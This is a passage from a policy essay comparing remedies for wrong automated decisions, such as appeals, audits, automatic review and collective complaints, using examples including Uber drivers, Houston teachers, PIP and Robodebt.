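The drivers' case has elements of both sides of this debate, because they used individual rights of access to build a collective complaint about the system. In *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*, Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues argue that Article 22 could work this way more generally. They compare it to the works councils that gave German employees a say in how companies ran their factories in the 1920s. They read the right to express a view and contest a decision as a way for workers to take part in how software manages them. A company can't make workers sign this right away in a contract, because it applies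 even when an exception allows the automated decision.

A union's challenge can also correct a system for other people. Houston's school district used a statistical model to evaluate teachers and dismissed some of them because of their scores. The company that designed the model wouldn't reveal how it worked. Lyons and colleagues report that twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that this secrecy left them unable to challenge the decisions meaningfully. The district then agreed in a settlement to stop dismissing teachers over scores that nobody could verify, which protected teachers who had never complained.

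Groups like these exist only where people share an employer, an app or a diagnosis and can find one another. Customers misjudged by a bank's model don't know who else it has misjudged. Yurrita and colleagues call for ways to structure individual and collective action. A bank or regulator could help by letting people attach their complaint to similar ones.

### Comparing the alternatives

The version of the invented agency with one bad rule gives a rough idea of how much time different remedies take. The rule causes 6,000 of the agency's 10,000 wrong refusals. Reviewers reverse 10% of those, 80% of the other wrong refusals and 5% of the correct refusals. This assumes that examining a file takes two hours.

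| Remedy | Staff hours | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeals, as before | 7,600 | 760 | 90 |
| Automatic review of all 100,000 refusals | 200,000 | 3,800 | 4,500 |
| Audit of 400 refusals, then a correction of the rule for everyone | 800, plus the work of reopening cases | About 6,000 | Few, if the new rule is right |

#### Random audits

The audit does so well because about 24 of the 40 wrong refusals in the sample would have the same cause, which a competent auditor would almost certainly notice. But someone has to check the cases against the statute rather than the agency's manual, and the agency then has to change the rule and reopen old cases. If the agency does neither, the audit corrects at most 40 refusals, at 20 hours per correction.

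The inspector general's audit of Medicare Advantage, which used only 247 files, is good evidence that auditing finds errors. Without an audit to measure the error rate, it's also hard to tell whether the other remedies are working.

#### Automatic review of refusals

Automatic review removes the obstacles that stop people from asking for one, which would help people who don't know their rights the most. But in the example, it takes roughly 120 full-time staff and reverses more correct refusals than wrong ones, because a 5% error rate on 90,000 correct refusals means 4,500 mistaken reversals. Reversing a correct refusal may do less harm than leaving a wrong one in place, particularly if the benefit is small and the claimant is poor. Still, the agency would be spending a great deal on reviews that don't make its decisions more accurate overall.

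Medicare Advantage's automatic referral is much narrower, because it doesn't reach the nearly nine in ten refusals that nobody appeals. An agency could instead automatically review the refusals most likely to be wrong, such as those where two databases disagree. If one group of 5,000 refusals contained 2,000 random mistakes, the same reviewers would take 10,000 hours to review the group, correcting 1,600 of the mistakes and reversing only 150 correct refusals.

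#### Duties that need no request

Preventing a mistake is usually cheaper than waiting for someone to challenge it. HMRC could have prevented thousands of wrong suspensions by checking its payroll records first. Solove similarly wants companies to look for anomalies in their records and audit them for accuracy.

A vague duty may achieve little. American credit bureaus are the companies best able to spot strange patterns in their reports, and they must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". But in a 2004 case against Experian, a federal appeals court held that the bureau didn't have to search its reports for anomalous information, partly because it processed so much data.

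The EU's Platform Work Directive sets more concrete requirements than this, including that a human make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Under these rules, a driver in the position of the 171 shouldn't have to ask for a human decision, although a platform could still give that decision to someone who only clicks "confirm".

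#### Published statistics on challenges

An organisation that already records refusals, challenges and reversals can easily publish the numbers. The evidence that publication alone changes anything is weak. In Medicare Advantage, the overturn rate stayed above 80% for years even though it was public.

The figures would be more useful if they included the reason for each reversal and the rule or software version behind the original decision. A regulator could then require an investigation when, for example, reviewers reverse ten refusals for the same reason. The threshold has to include a count, not just a rate, because an agency could lower its overturn rate by attracting more weak appeals. An agency might also hide a pattern by attributing each reversal to new evidence, so the regulator would have to check some of the files.

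#### Collective complaints

Collective complaints cost the public little until a regulator or court takes them up, and they can address problems that no single person could prove. The Uber and Houston teachers' cases are evidence that they can work. But researchers mostly hear about complaints that succeeded, and there is no reliable count of those that didn't. Collective complaints also depend on organisations such as the LDH choosing to take a case. Six years is too long to wait for someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent, so people affected still need a quick individual remedy while the collective case continues.

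#### Extending a ruling to everyone in the same position

When one person wins because a rule was unlawful, the law could require the agency to find everyone else it applied that rule to and correct their cases too. This would have changed Robodebt more than a higher appeal rate would have. The agency would need a way to dispute the ruling, because a first-tier tribunal can be wrong. It could have, say, three months to either appeal or apply the ruling to everyone affected.

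British governments have sometimes corrected other people's cases after a successful challenge to a decision made by officials. In November 2016, a tribunal ruled that PIP, a disability benefit, should take more account of the psychological distress some people feel when they travel. The government first changed the regulations to avoid the ruling, but a court struck the change down. In January 2018, the government agreed to go back through about 1.6 million claims to find people who should have received more. It backdated payments only to the date of the 2016 ruling, in line with a British rule that limits what other claimants can recover for the time before a test case.

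The work needed to find other decisions with the same error depends largely on record-keeping, as Australian officials found when they had to search for Robodebt cases by hand. If an agency stores the software version, data and rule behind every decision, it can find the affected cases with a database query.
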